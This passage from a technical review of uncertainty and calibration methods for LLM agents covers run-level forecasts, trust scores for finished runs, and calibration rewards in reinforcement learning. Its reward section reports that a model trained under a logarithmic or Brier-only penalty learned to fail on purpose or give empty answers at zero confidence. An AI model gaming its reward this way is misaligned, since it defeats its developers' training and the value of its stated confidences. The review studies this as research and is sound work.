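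The new label rules out the coin example in which the run never succeeds, because that task is lost from the start and a confidence of 1/2 in the first step is no longer calibrated. But the product rule can still fail, although Lin and colleagues conclude that the new label prevents this. When one coin makes both steps succeed or fail together, each step has a chance of 1/2 under the new label, so the product is 1/4, yet the run succeeds half the time. The new label only prevents the product of calibrated confidences from being too high on average. Getting the right answer still requires multiplying conditional chances.

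The label is also hard to obtain during a run, because it requires knowing whether the task can still be completed, which is most of what the confidence estimate was meant to provide. Researchers can restart an agent many times from the same state and count how often it succeeds. This measures that agent's chances of success from that state, which may be low even when the task can still be completed.

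### A run as one joint distribution

Oh and colleagues start from everything that could happen in a run instead of from success at each step. Let Aᵢ be the agent's action at turn i, Oᵢ the reply from the user or a tool, and Eᵢ the state of the environment, meaning the conversation log and the database. The probability of the whole run is then

P(run) = P(E₀, O₀) × ∏ᵢ P(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) P(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ)

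The first factor covers the task and the user's opening request. Each turn then contributes one factor for the agent's choice and another for the reply. The state needs no factor of its own, because the formulation assumes that a fixed rule updates it. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, where U stands for uncertainty:

U(run) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σᵢ [U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ)]

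Many older measures include only part of this sum. Measures for single questions cover the uncertainty of one answer, and those for chains of reasoning usually use only the action terms, the largest of them, or a weighted average. The full sum also includes the user's ambiguity and the unpredictability of tools, which a measure of the agent's own choices leaves out.

The sum isn't a probability of success. Oh and colleagues require a good measure to be lower on average for successful runs than for failed ones, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. When an agent could equally well open either of two menus, the choice increases the sum even though neither option makes failure more likely. The paper lists this problem of several valid actions as unsolved.

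The sum also can't fall as the run goes on, because every term is zero or more. This is one of four technical challenges that the paper identifies for agents. Suppose a flight-booking agent asks the customer which date she wants. The question and her answer add two terms, even though the agent now knows better what to do. The sum measures how unpredictable the conversation is, while the question reduces doubt about what the customer wants. Oh and colleagues argue that a useful measure for agents has to fall when an agent gathers information.

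The paper sketches a measure that lets interaction reduce uncertainty. A classifier (possibly another language model) picks out the turns in which the agent seeks information and its statements or tool inputs are grounded in the record. For those turns, the measure subtracts the amount of information the reply gives about the user's original request. Other turns add uncertainty as before. The paper acknowledges that this amount is hard to estimate from text. The argument that interaction can reduce uncertainty is convincing, but the proposed measure remains untested because the paper's experiments cover only simple averages over the run.

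The experiments used 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with one run per task. The AUROC values were mostly weak, as described earlier. Rank correlations with success were statistically significant only for GPT-4.1 in telecom, where verbalized confidence had the highest correlation, at 0.33. Oh and colleagues plotted average uncertainty over successful and failed runs. The two groups overlapped heavily, and in telecom, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones.

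They take this as a sign that a measure must distinguish between kinds of action. It is better evidence for the narrower point that falling uncertainty does not guarantee success, since an agent that settles on a wrong diagnosis also becomes more certain. The measure they sketch might not fix this, because it would also fall in a run where the agent asked good questions and then made the wrong change.

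The terms for replies are also hard to estimate in practice. When the researchers used the agent's model to calculate how likely the simulated user's messages were, its probabilities differed markedly from those of the model that wrote them. A separate model prompted to act as an impartial observer came closer in many cases. The probabilities from an agent's own model are therefore a doubtful measure of the uncertainty in what users will say.

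### Forecasts along the way

A more direct approach is to ask the agent at every step for the chance that the whole run will succeed, then compare each forecast with the outcome. This requires no step labels or assumptions about repair. Lin and colleagues call the resulting measure trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). It is ordinary ECE computed over the forecasts, called checkpoints, from all runs.

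They first tried it on 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agent, again Qwen2.5-32B, had at most six steps, and at each one it could search for an article or give its answer. It answered 65.7% of the questions correctly. Its TC-ECE over 954 checkpoints was 0.125. That average seems tolerable, but the gap between forecast and success rate drifts a lot over a run. The table gives this gap at each step, rounded to two decimals. A positive gap means overconfidence.

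| Step | Success rate | Average forecast | Gap | Gap after correction | Runs still going |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.49 | −0.17 | −0.07 | 300 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.63 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 299 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.84 | +0.16 | +0.01 | 256 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.62 | +0.28 | +0.26 | 55 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.56 | +0.28 | +0.32 | 29 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.45 | +0.32 | +0.41 | 15 |

The agent starts out underconfident and ends up overconfident, and the two errors partly cancel in the pooled score. Isotonic regression, which can change the scale of the forecasts but can't reverse their order, cuts the pooled TC-ECE to 0.028. However, the column of corrected gaps shows that the gaps at steps 5 and 6 get worse. About 90% of the checkpoints come from the first three steps, so a correction fitted to all of them mostly improves the forecasts at those steps.

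The late overconfidence arises because, after step 3, the forecasts fall but the success rate falls faster. Easy questions are finished by then, and the remaining runs are mostly going badly. The loss of easy questions can't be the whole explanation, because forecasts in the last quarter of each run are also overconfident when checkpoints are grouped by the fraction of the run completed, which includes the short runs again. The drift between early and late steps is well supported for this agent, since it was positive in all 5,000 samples that the researchers drew by resampling whole runs. Whole runs are the right unit to resample because checkpoints from one run share an outcome.

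Expected calibration error (ECE) ignores the sign of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it would not have revealed this pattern. The worst step's ECE was 2.3 times the pooled value, but the ratio was typically 2.2 for a simulated forecaster with perfect calibration at every step, because the late groups are small.

The late overconfidence appeared in all four combinations of model and task that Lin and colleagues tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same HotpotQA questions correctly (71.7%), but it was overconfident at every step and its TC-ECE was twice as high, at 0.248. Its gap at late steps was 0.608, though this was measured at only 13 checkpoints. On ALFWorld, the gap rose from −0.117 over the first ten steps to +0.420 over the last ten for Qwen3.5-9B, and from +0.301 to +0.832 for Llama. The early gap can therefore be negative or positive, depending on the model.

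It is too early to conclude that late overconfidence is general. The only evidence from long runs comes from two small models in one simulated household, but in the coding runs in the previous section, Claude's average estimate fell below its true success rate by the last checkpoint.

The ALFWorld agents also stated a confidence in each action, and these confidences were too low throughout the run. Late in the run, both models were underconfident about the next step but overconfident about the task. A developer would have to work out a separate correction for each estimate.

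### A forecast that only counts steps

Runs still going at a late step are often the ones that fail, so the step number alone helps predict whether a run will fail. Lin and colleagues fitted a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken and compared it with the agents' forecasts on ALFWorld.

| Agent | Score | TC-ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Stated forecast | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
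| | Forecast after correction | 0.008 | 0.196 | 0.549 |
| | Product of step confidences | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.732 |
| | Step number only | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stated forecast | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| | Forecast after correction | <0.001 | 0.098 | 0.498 |
| | Product of step confidences | 0.093 | 0.109 | 0.662 |
| | Step number only | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

The stated forecasts did worse than the step counter on every measure for both models, and the differences remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The easiest type of chore took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time, so a high step count was a strong sign that a run would fail. The product of step confidences ranked Qwen's checkpoints about as well as the counter did, but the product also reflects the step count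 because it shrinks with every step.

On HotpotQA, by contrast, the comparison between forecast and step counter was inconclusive for Qwen2.5-32B. Gemini's runs there were so short and uniform that the counter's AUROC was 0.495, about chance level. The model's forecasts ranked checkpoints significantly better but were still much worse calibrated. Whether a stated forecast adds anything to the step number therefore has to be measured for each agent and task.

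The comparison also slightly favours the step counter, which was trained on labelled runs, while the agents stated their forecasts without any training. More importantly, the counter gives the same score to every run at step 20, so it can't help choose which of those runs to check. Its AUROC comes entirely from comparing checkpoints at different steps. A forecast could have a lower pooled AUROC than the counter and still be the only useful signal for comparing runs at the same step.

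The baseline must not use the run's final length. On HotpotQA, adding it raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645, but the final length is unknown while the agent is still working. It also partly reveals the outcome, since 77% of runs that stopped after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit.

Llama's forecasts ranked checkpoints worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.293. Checkpoints from failed runs usually received higher forecasts than those from successful ones. Isotonic regression couldn't reverse this order, so it flattened the forecasts to nearly the same value, about 0.11, which is the share of checkpoints that came from successful runs. The flattened forecasts had the best TC-ECE in the table, even though they are almost no help in predicting which runs will fail.

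## How can a finished run be scored for trust?

When a run ends, someone has to decide whether to accept its result or check it. The run's record holds a signal for every step, such as the token probabilities of each action, but the person deciding needs one score for the whole run. Multiplying the step confidences gives a wrong estimate when steps depend on each other, so researchers have tried other ways of combining them. These methods don't change the agent and use only the run's record or repeated runs of the same task. Unlike alarms raised during a run, they can also use its final length.

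### Last, mean and lowest

Suppose the web-shop agent takes five steps. It opens the account page (confidence 0.95), opens the order list (0.90), picks an order (0.40), types the new address (0.90) and saves it (0.95). The third step is doubtful because the latest order is cancelled. The last step's confidence is 0.95, the mean over all five steps is 0.82 and the lowest is 0.40.

A second run with 0.75 at every step scores 0.75 on all three summaries. The first run scores higher than that on the last step and the mean, but far lower on the lowest step. The lowest step is the best guide here, because an agent that has picked the wrong order can still type and save the address flawlessly. But longer runs are more likely to include a doubtful step that does no harm, so their lowest confidence tends to be lower. The mean can hide a doubtful step that matters when a run is long. Fifteen more routine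 steps at 0.95 would raise the first run's mean from 0.82 to 0.92 without making it any clearer which order the customer meant.

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested whether such summaries work on real agents. They ran five models (gpt-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3) on 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL-v4, a function-calling benchmark, and on the retail, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. For each turn they computed three scores: the product of the token probabilities, a version corrected for the number of tokens, and a score based on entropy. They counted only the tokens of the action, not the reasoning before it. Tool-calling interfaces often don't provide token probabilities, so the agents had to write their actions as text.

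The results depended heavily on how the turn scores were summarized. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the mean of the product over all turns had an AUROC of 0.73, but the same score from the first turn alone had 0.23. Results also varied by dataset. For gpt-4o-mini, the lowest length-corrected probability had an AUROC of 0.72 in retail and 0.24 in telecom. Of the 240 combinations of score, summary, model and dataset, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, and 21 of those had a 95% interval entirely below it. If every score were unrelated to success, chance would produce about six such intervals, so some of these scores do rank failures above successes.

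Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, found the same reversal in Qwen3.5-27B, whose sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.205 on airline tasks. That is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, although they describe it as close to guessing. Repetition may be the cause. An agent stuck in a loop produces predictable actions, so their token probabilities are high. In the failed runs they examined, the riskiest step had an average repetition score of 0.981. They didn't publish the same figure for successful runs, so this explanation remains a guess.

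### Weighting the steps

A natural improvement is to give more weight to the steps that matter. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, do this for agents that alternate between a thought, an action and an observation. The uncertainty Uᵢ of step i is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in its thought and action. Each step also gets a weight Wᵢ, which grows as the agent's situation gets worse, and the score for N steps is a root mean square:

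U(run) = √[ (1/N) × Σᵢ (Wᵢ Uᵢ)² ]

Squaring gives large uncertainties more influence. In the shop example, if each step's uncertainty is one minus its confidence, the mean uncertainty is 0.18 for the first run and 0.25 for the steady run, so the first run ranks as more trustworthy. With all weights equal to 1, the root mean square is 0.28 for the first run and still 0.25 for the steady run, so the steady run ranks higher. Doubling the weight of the doubtful step raises the first run's score to 0.54.

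SAUP calculates the weights from two distances. One measures how far the run has drifted from the question, and the other measures how badly an observation fits the action that produced it. A small language model trained on reading comprehension scores how well two texts match, and SAUP uses the inverse of that score as the distance. The simple version of SAUP adds the two distances. The preferred version feeds them to a hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of unobserved states from noisy measurements. The three states are on course, moderately off course and far off course. Training the model requires example runs in which each step is labeled with its state.

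Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP with Llama 3 and GPT-4o on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, 229 from StrategyQA and ten from each subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The baselines were entropy, semantic entropy, likelihood and the model's own probability that its answer is true. They claim that SAUP improved AUROC by 20% in the best case. In all these tasks the agent looks things up and gives a short answer, so the results are weak evidence about agents that change something, such as an order.

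Two later comparisons were less favourable to SAUP. Ma and colleagues used it as a baseline with six open models, and its average AUROC was higher than plain entropy's on every model, but only by 0.004 to 0.050. Bouchard and Chauhan tried an imitation of SAUP on τ²-bench and got an average AUROC of 0.43, worse than guessing. They warn that this isn't a fair test of the original, since their runs had no separate thoughts and no labelled states. Still, the weights made almost no difference in their test, where the hidden Markov version scored 0.427 and the unweighted root mean square 0.426. If the step uncertainties rank runs backwards, reweighting them is unlikely to help much.

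### What a step inherits

UProp, a 2025 method by Duan and colleagues, divides a decision's uncertainty into a part that belongs to the decision itself and a part that it inherits from earlier steps. An identity from information theory expresses this division. For the action Aₜ at step t,

H(Aₜ) = H(Aₜ | history) + I(Aₜ; history)

H is entropy and I is mutual information, which measures how much the history determines the action. Suppose the shop agent is equally likely to open either of two orders and then always edits the one it opened. Given the history, the edit has no uncertainty. Before the run, it has one bit of uncertainty because the agent could edit either order. That whole bit counts toward the edit's uncertainty, so the edit doesn't look safe merely because it follows from the step before.

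The division also handles the two menus that lead to the same form, because the next action is the same either way and so inherits no uncertainty from the choice. The inherited part is hard to estimate because it depends on how likely the action would have been under other histories, and the record contains only one. UProp approximates the inherited part with pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the factor by which the history made the action more likely. Neither part reveals an agent that makes the same mistake every time, because its actions are perfectly predictable.

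Ma and colleagues propose a different design, called RUPA, which also lets doubt pass from one step to another but follows specific connections between steps. A program turns the run into a graph whose nodes are instructions, actions, tool calls and observations. It uses text similarity and simple cues to link each step to earlier ones, for instance because the step repeats an action, continues a partial solution or responds to an error. In the shop run, typing the address continues the choice of order, so it takes on the doubt from that choice. A link from step i to step t has the weight

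wᵢₜ = ρ × r × 0.8^(age − 1)

where ρ is the reliability of that type of link, r is its strength, and age is how many steps ago step i occurred. By default, repetition has the highest strength (0.95) and simple succession the lowest (0.35). The uncertainty that reaches step t along the graph is

Gₜ = Σᵢ wᵢₜ (Pᵢ + Qᵢₜ) / Σᵢ wᵢₜ

Here Pᵢ is the uncertainty stored at the earlier step, and Qᵢₜ grows as the current step becomes less similar to the original task. RUPA then mixes this with a running average mₜ of past uncertainty and adds the step's own uncertainty Uₜ:

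Rₜ = Uₜ + 0.7 Gₜ + 0.3 mₜ

The result, Rₜ, feeds into later steps. By default, links reach back only five steps, so uncertainty from further back affects a step through the steps in between or the running average. The method requires token probabilities. Its weights depend on how much each type of link varies between runs rather than on which runs succeeded.

Ma and colleagues tested RUPA on τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and GAIA (questions for general assistants). The table shows each method's AUROC averaged over the six models, and how often it was the best of the six methods across the 18 model-benchmark pairs. Tracer is another recent method that aggregates risk signals over a run.

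| Method | Average AUROC | Best in |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.636 | 0 of 18 |
| Sequence probability | 0.640 | 0 of 18 |
| UProp | 0.663 | 2 of 18 |
| SAUP | 0.666 | 1 of 18 |
| Tracer | 0.670 | 1 of 18 |
| RUPA | 0.706 | 14 of 18 |

RUPA's lead is fairly consistent but small, and the averages have no confidence intervals. It also failed clearly with GPT-OSS-120B, where its AUROC was exactly 0.5 (chance level) on Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.577 on τ²-bench, compared with 0.716 for UProp. The comparison measures only ranking, so it doesn't show that a RUPA score can be read as a probability.

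The links themselves seem to help. With MiniMax-M2.7, replacing them with random ones lowered the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681, about the same as removing the graph (0.678). Puzzlingly, removing half the links in the same test cut the area under the precision–recall curve, a second measure of ranking, from 0.81 to 0.65. That is below the 0.75 for plain entropy, which had a lower AUROC than the weakened RUPA.

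The formulas also make the totals grow as the run goes on, because each step adds its own uncertainty to an average of earlier totals. Ma and colleagues don't discuss this effect. Suppose every step has an uncertainty of 0.2, links only to the step before it and stays close to the goal. The first three totals are then 0.20, 0.40 and 0.57. Unless the final aggregation removes this growth, RUPA's score partly depends on the number of steps.

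### Learning from labelled runs

All these formulas assume in advance which patterns are bad signs. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* presents Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which learns them from runs with known outcomes. It summarizes the token probabilities of a run in 48 features:

- 19 describe how confidence changes between steps and between tokens, such as the largest drop.
- 14 describe the first and last steps.
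- 10 describe how steady the signals are.
- 5 describe the run's size, including the number of steps and the average number of tokens per step.

Logistic regression then turns the feature vector x into a probability of success:

C = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The weights w and the constant b are learned from labelled runs. One version keeps all 48 features and shrinks their weights, while a reduced version sets many weights to zero. The researchers used up to 500 runs from each of eight benchmarks, most of them sets of questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each answer was right, and it agreed with human experts in 90–95% of the cases the experts checked.

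The table compares the reduced version with the average token probability of the last step, before and after temperature scaling (a correction with one adjustable number). SimpleQA contains factual questions, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains questions that are hard even for experts.

| Dataset | Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
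| SimpleQA | Last step | 0.101 | 0.186 | 0.699 |
| | Last step, scaled | 0.071 | 0.178 | 0.698 |
| | HTC | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | Last step | 0.424 | 0.413 | 0.614 |
| | Last step, scaled | 0.139 | 0.258 | 0.610 |
| | HTC | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
| HLE | Last step | 0.686 | 0.561 | 0.604 |
| | Last step, scaled | 0.436 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
| | HTC | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

The drop in ECE on HLE, from 0.686 to 0.031, is probably the least impressive result, despite its size. The last-step score is far too high almost everywhere on HLE, so its ECE is the average amount by which it overstates success. Subtracting 0.686 from every score would remove that excess and lower the Brier score by 0.686², or 0.471. That leaves 0.090, the same Brier score HTC achieves with its features. Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because it moves a confidence towards 0.5 but never past it,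 and, judging by the Brier scores, only about one HLE run in ten succeeded. Temperature scaling is therefore a weak baseline on hard tasks.

The gains on the other two datasets are more convincing. By the same arithmetic, a constant shift would at best lower the last-step Brier score to about 0.233 on GPQA and 0.176 on SimpleQA, while HTC reaches 0.213 and 0.140. HTC's AUROC is also higher, by 0.09 and 0.05. The features contain information about which runs fail, but not enough to separate failed runs cleanly from successful ones.

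*Agentic Confidence Calibration* also proves that the best possible predictor using the whole run is at least as good as the best possible one using only the last step. This guarantee doesn't extend to a predictor fitted to a few hundred runs. The reduced version had a lower Brier score than the full version on all eight benchmarks. On the 165 GAIA runs, the full version scored 0.265, worse than giving every run a probability of 0.5, while the reduced version kept about five features and scored 0.233. More flexible models also did poorly with little data. On SimpleQA, neural networks and boosted decision trees had higher errors than HTC, and their errors varied more between samples.

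### Asking the agent or running it again

Token probabilities measure how likely the agent was to generate the text of its actions. The other two sources of evidence are the agent's assessment of its own run and the results when it attempts the task again.

To have a model judge its own run, Bouchard and Chauhan gave it the record up to its last action, along with its rules and tools. They then used one extra call either to ask for a stated probability of success or to measure the probability of the token "True". On BFCL-v4, the probability of "True" worked well for all five models, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85. On airline tasks, its AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.66. Competence doesn't explain the difference between models, because Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both solved 74% of the airline tasks but had AUROCs of 0.36 and 0.66.

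To test repetition, the researchers ran each task three more times with some randomness and compared each new run with the original. The results depended on what they compared. Comparing first actions was almost useless on τ²-bench, since the agent nearly always starts with a message to the user. Comparing closing messages, which is the closest equivalent to comparing answers to a single question, worked in some cases but was no better than chance for several models on telecom tasks. Two methods adapted to runs did better. One measures how much the sets of tools used in the two runs overlap. The other uses a separate model to judge whether both runs led to the same outcome, even if the steps differed.

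The table averages the best AUROC of each family over the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

| Family | Extra work per task | Scores to choose from | Average of the best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 12 | 0.628 |
| Self-judgment | One call | 2 | 0.691 |
| Same closing message | Three runs | 1 | 0.603 |
| Same actions | Three runs | 4 | 0.705 |
| Same outcome, by a judge | Three runs and three short calls | 1 | 0.686 |

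Picking the best of several scores after seeing the results favors families with more scores. Token probabilities still ranked fourth, even with twelve scores to pick from in each combination. The outcome judge is probably the strongest single method in the table, since its one score nearly matched the best of four action scores. These differences are uncertain because eight of the 20 combinations had fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures. On airline tasks, the best repetition score beat the best self-judgment for every model, but only the gap for Qwen3.5-9B (0.87 against 0.43) was clearly larger than chance would explain.

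Like sampled answers to a question, repeated runs can agree on a mistake. On τ²-bench, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs in which both runs succeeded, 22% of pairs in which one did, and 40% of pairs in which both failed. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of success for an agent that usually fails. With gpt-4o-mini on telecom tasks, where only 11% of runs succeeded, the judge-based score had an AUROC of 0.34. Bouchard and Chauhan checked the judge against the final state of the database in 1,365 pairs and found 88% precision and 93% recall. But they left out the hard cases, in which both runs failed, because the database can't show whether two wrong results are equivalent.

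More extra runs would probably help. The judge-based score's average AUROC on τ²-bench rose from 0.63 with one extra run to 0.68 with three, and it was still improving. The judge costs about $0.002 per task, so nearly all the expense comes from the extra runs.

### Counting turns

Bouchard and Chauhan also measured how well the number of turns alone predicts success, treating shorter runs as more likely to succeed. The table gives averages over the fifteen combinations of model and τ²-bench domain.

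| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same outcome in three repeats, by a judge | 0.68 |
| Number of turns | 0.66 |
| Number of tool calls | 0.63 |
| Self-judgment (probability of "True") | 0.59 |
| Best fixed summary of token probabilities | 0.53 |
| SAUP-like weighting | 0.43 |

Counting a run's turns requires no extra model calls and scores trust nearly as well as three extra runs with a judge. On airline tasks, turn count ranked runs better than self-judgment for all five models. In telecom, however, its AUROC was 0.83 for Qwen2.5-7B but 0.40, worse than chance, for gpt-4o-mini, whose successful runs were slightly longer than its failed ones.

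As on ALFWorld, hard tasks take more steps, and lost agents wander or repeat themselves. Some of the link between length and failure also comes from the grading, since τ²-bench counts a run that reaches the step limit as a failure. A score for a finished run can use length, but a fair test has to show what the score adds beyond length. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues list a length-only score among their baselines. Bouchard and Chauhan list one next to their other scores but don't combine it with them, so we still don't know how much self-judgment or repetition adds once the number of turns is known.

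HTC tested groups of features separately on 3,446 runs pooled from seven datasets. The five size features alone had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.843 for all 48 features. The other 43 add something, but size accounts for most of the improvement over guessing. The 0.843 also overstates how well HTC ranks runs within a single dataset. Pooling makes ranking easier because a score can do well just by recognizing that a run comes from a hard dataset, and long runs often come from hard datasets. On the individual datasets, the AUROC of HTC's reduced version was between 0.64 and 0.82.

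### A new task or a new agent

A fitted calibrator learns both which runs look worse and how often runs succeed, but the success rate transfers less well to other benchmarks. The reduced version of HTC, trained on MMLU-Pro (a harder form of MMLU), ranked HLE runs as well as a calibrator trained on HLE, with an AUROC of 0.645 against 0.644. Its ECE, however, was 0.504 against 0.031, because it predicted far more successes than occurred on HLE. Labelling some HLE runs and shifting the predicted probabilities to match their success rate would remove most of that error. If the true success rate is 10%, a hundred labelled runs would usually estimate it to within about six percentage points.

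Even calibration can transfer between similar tasks. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly better than the 0.082 of one trained on HotpotQA itself. On GPQA, the SimpleQA calibrator did worse than one trained on GPQA in both calibration (ECE of 0.304 versus 0.102) and ranking (AUROC of 0.629 versus 0.706).

The researchers also trained a general calibrator on seven datasets and tested it on GAIA, which was not among them. They emphasize its ECE of 0.118, which was better than the 0.142 of a calibrator trained on GAIA. But its Brier score was worse (0.245 against 0.233), and so was its AUROC (0.647 against 0.686). A Brier score of 0.245 is barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. The general calibrator is therefore a reasonable starting point where no labels exist, but it is not close to the universal reliability layer the researchers hope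 for.

Less is known about how well a calibrator works on a different agent. HTC improved on the baselines for six models and in two agent frameworks, but its transfer tests changed the task and kept the model fixed. The τ²-bench results suggest that moving a calibrator between models is risky even when the task stays the same. On telecom tasks, the mean sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.36 for gpt-oss-20b, with margins of error of about 0.15 and 0.11. If a calibrator trained on Qwen3.5-9B's runs gave higher scores to runs with a higher mean probability, it would tend to score gpt-oss-20b's failed runs above its successful ones.

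## How can a reward teach a model to state its chance of being right?

A developer can train a model to state its confidence more accurately, instead of scoring its runs after they finish. Researchers developed methods for this on single questions, where the model gives one answer and a program checks it. The training methods for agents build on that work.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing

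Models that reason before they answer usually learn through reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with a chance p of being right then has an expected reward of p. A guess with p = 0.05 gets 0.05 on average and "I don't know" gets 0, so training favours the guess. The reward is the same whether the model states a confidence of 0.05 or 1.00, because it depends only on whether the answer is correct.

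In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA questions and then asked for its confidence. It answered 63.0% of the test questions correctly but nearly always gave a confidence between 0.9 and 1. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, the same scores it would have got by writing 1.00 for every answer.

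The base model had an even higher ECE on HotpotQA (0.53), but only because it got more answers wrong. On six other datasets, where training barely changed accuracy, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

### Adding the squared error

The remedy in the same paper is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence:

R = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score of a single answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer with full confidence, −1 for a wrong answer with full confidence, and 0 for a wrong answer with zero confidence.

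If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

E[R] = p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so a model gets the highest expected reward, p², by stating its true chance of being right. If p = 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average. Stating 1 earns 1 six times in ten and −1 four times in ten, an average of 0.20, and stating 0.3 earns an average of 0.27. A scoring rule is called proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score.

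When the model honestly states its chance p of being right, its average reward is p². This grows with p, so the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A rival answer with a 0.3 chance of being right would get an average reward of 0.09.

The reward also favours distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of being right on half its questions and a 0.3 chance on the rest. If it writes 0.6 every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its average reward is 0.36, compared with 0.45 if it writes 0.9 for the easy questions and 0.3 for the hard ones.

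The extra term also lets GRPO learn from a hard question even when every attempt fails. A right-or-wrong reward gives all of those attempts 0, but RLCR gives the less confident ones more. However, RLCR weakens the incentive to get better at hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.10 to the expected right-or-wrong reward but only 0.03 to p².

### Why the penalty needs a limit

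Another proper scoring rule, common in machine learning, is the logarithmic penalty: −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If it replaces the squared error, an honest model expects to earn

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

An answer with an even chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 incurs no penalty and earns 0, so the model does better by failing on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

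Damani and colleagues derive a general condition. Let λ be the reward for a correct answer, and let S(p,1) and S(p,0) be the penalties for a right and a wrong answer given with confidence p. An honest model never loses by choosing a likelier answer if and only if

S(p,1) − S(p,0) ≤ λ for every p

With the squared error, the left side is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough. With the logarithm, the left side is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite λ satisfies the condition. In practice, a large λ nearly solves the problem. With λ = 10, failing on purpose gives a higher expected reward only when the best answer has a chance of being right below about one in 8,000.

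To test whether a model would learn the exploit, the researchers built a small prediction game. The model was given up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one, or it could answer −1 with confidence 0. Under the logarithmic penalty, it answered −1 nearly every time, which gave it a perfect Brier score and ECE but an accuracy of 0. Under the squared error, it kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

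On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version didn't collapse. Its accuracy was 59.5% and its ECE was 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the squared-error version. The paper suggests that the exploit depends on the data and the size of the model. The game's prompt also offered the exploit explicitly, whereas on HotpotQA the model would have had to discover it.

A bounded penalty doesn't help if the reward for correctness is missing. When training rewarded only the Brier term, the model soon gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, and accuracy fell to zero. Applying the Brier reward only to the text after the answer prevented this collapse and kept accuracy at 62.0%. The resulting confidences were fairly well calibrated (ECE 0.08) but hardly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53).

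### RLCR against a separate classifier

For the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions or 15,000 mathematics problems. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong, and then gave its confidence.

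The main alternative is a classifier: a second 7B model that reads the first model's reasoning and answer and predicts whether the answer is right. In the table, "elsewhere" means the average over datasets outside the training domain, six for HotpotQA and five for mathematics.

| Trained on | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
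| HotpotQA | Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| | The same, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| | The same, plus classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

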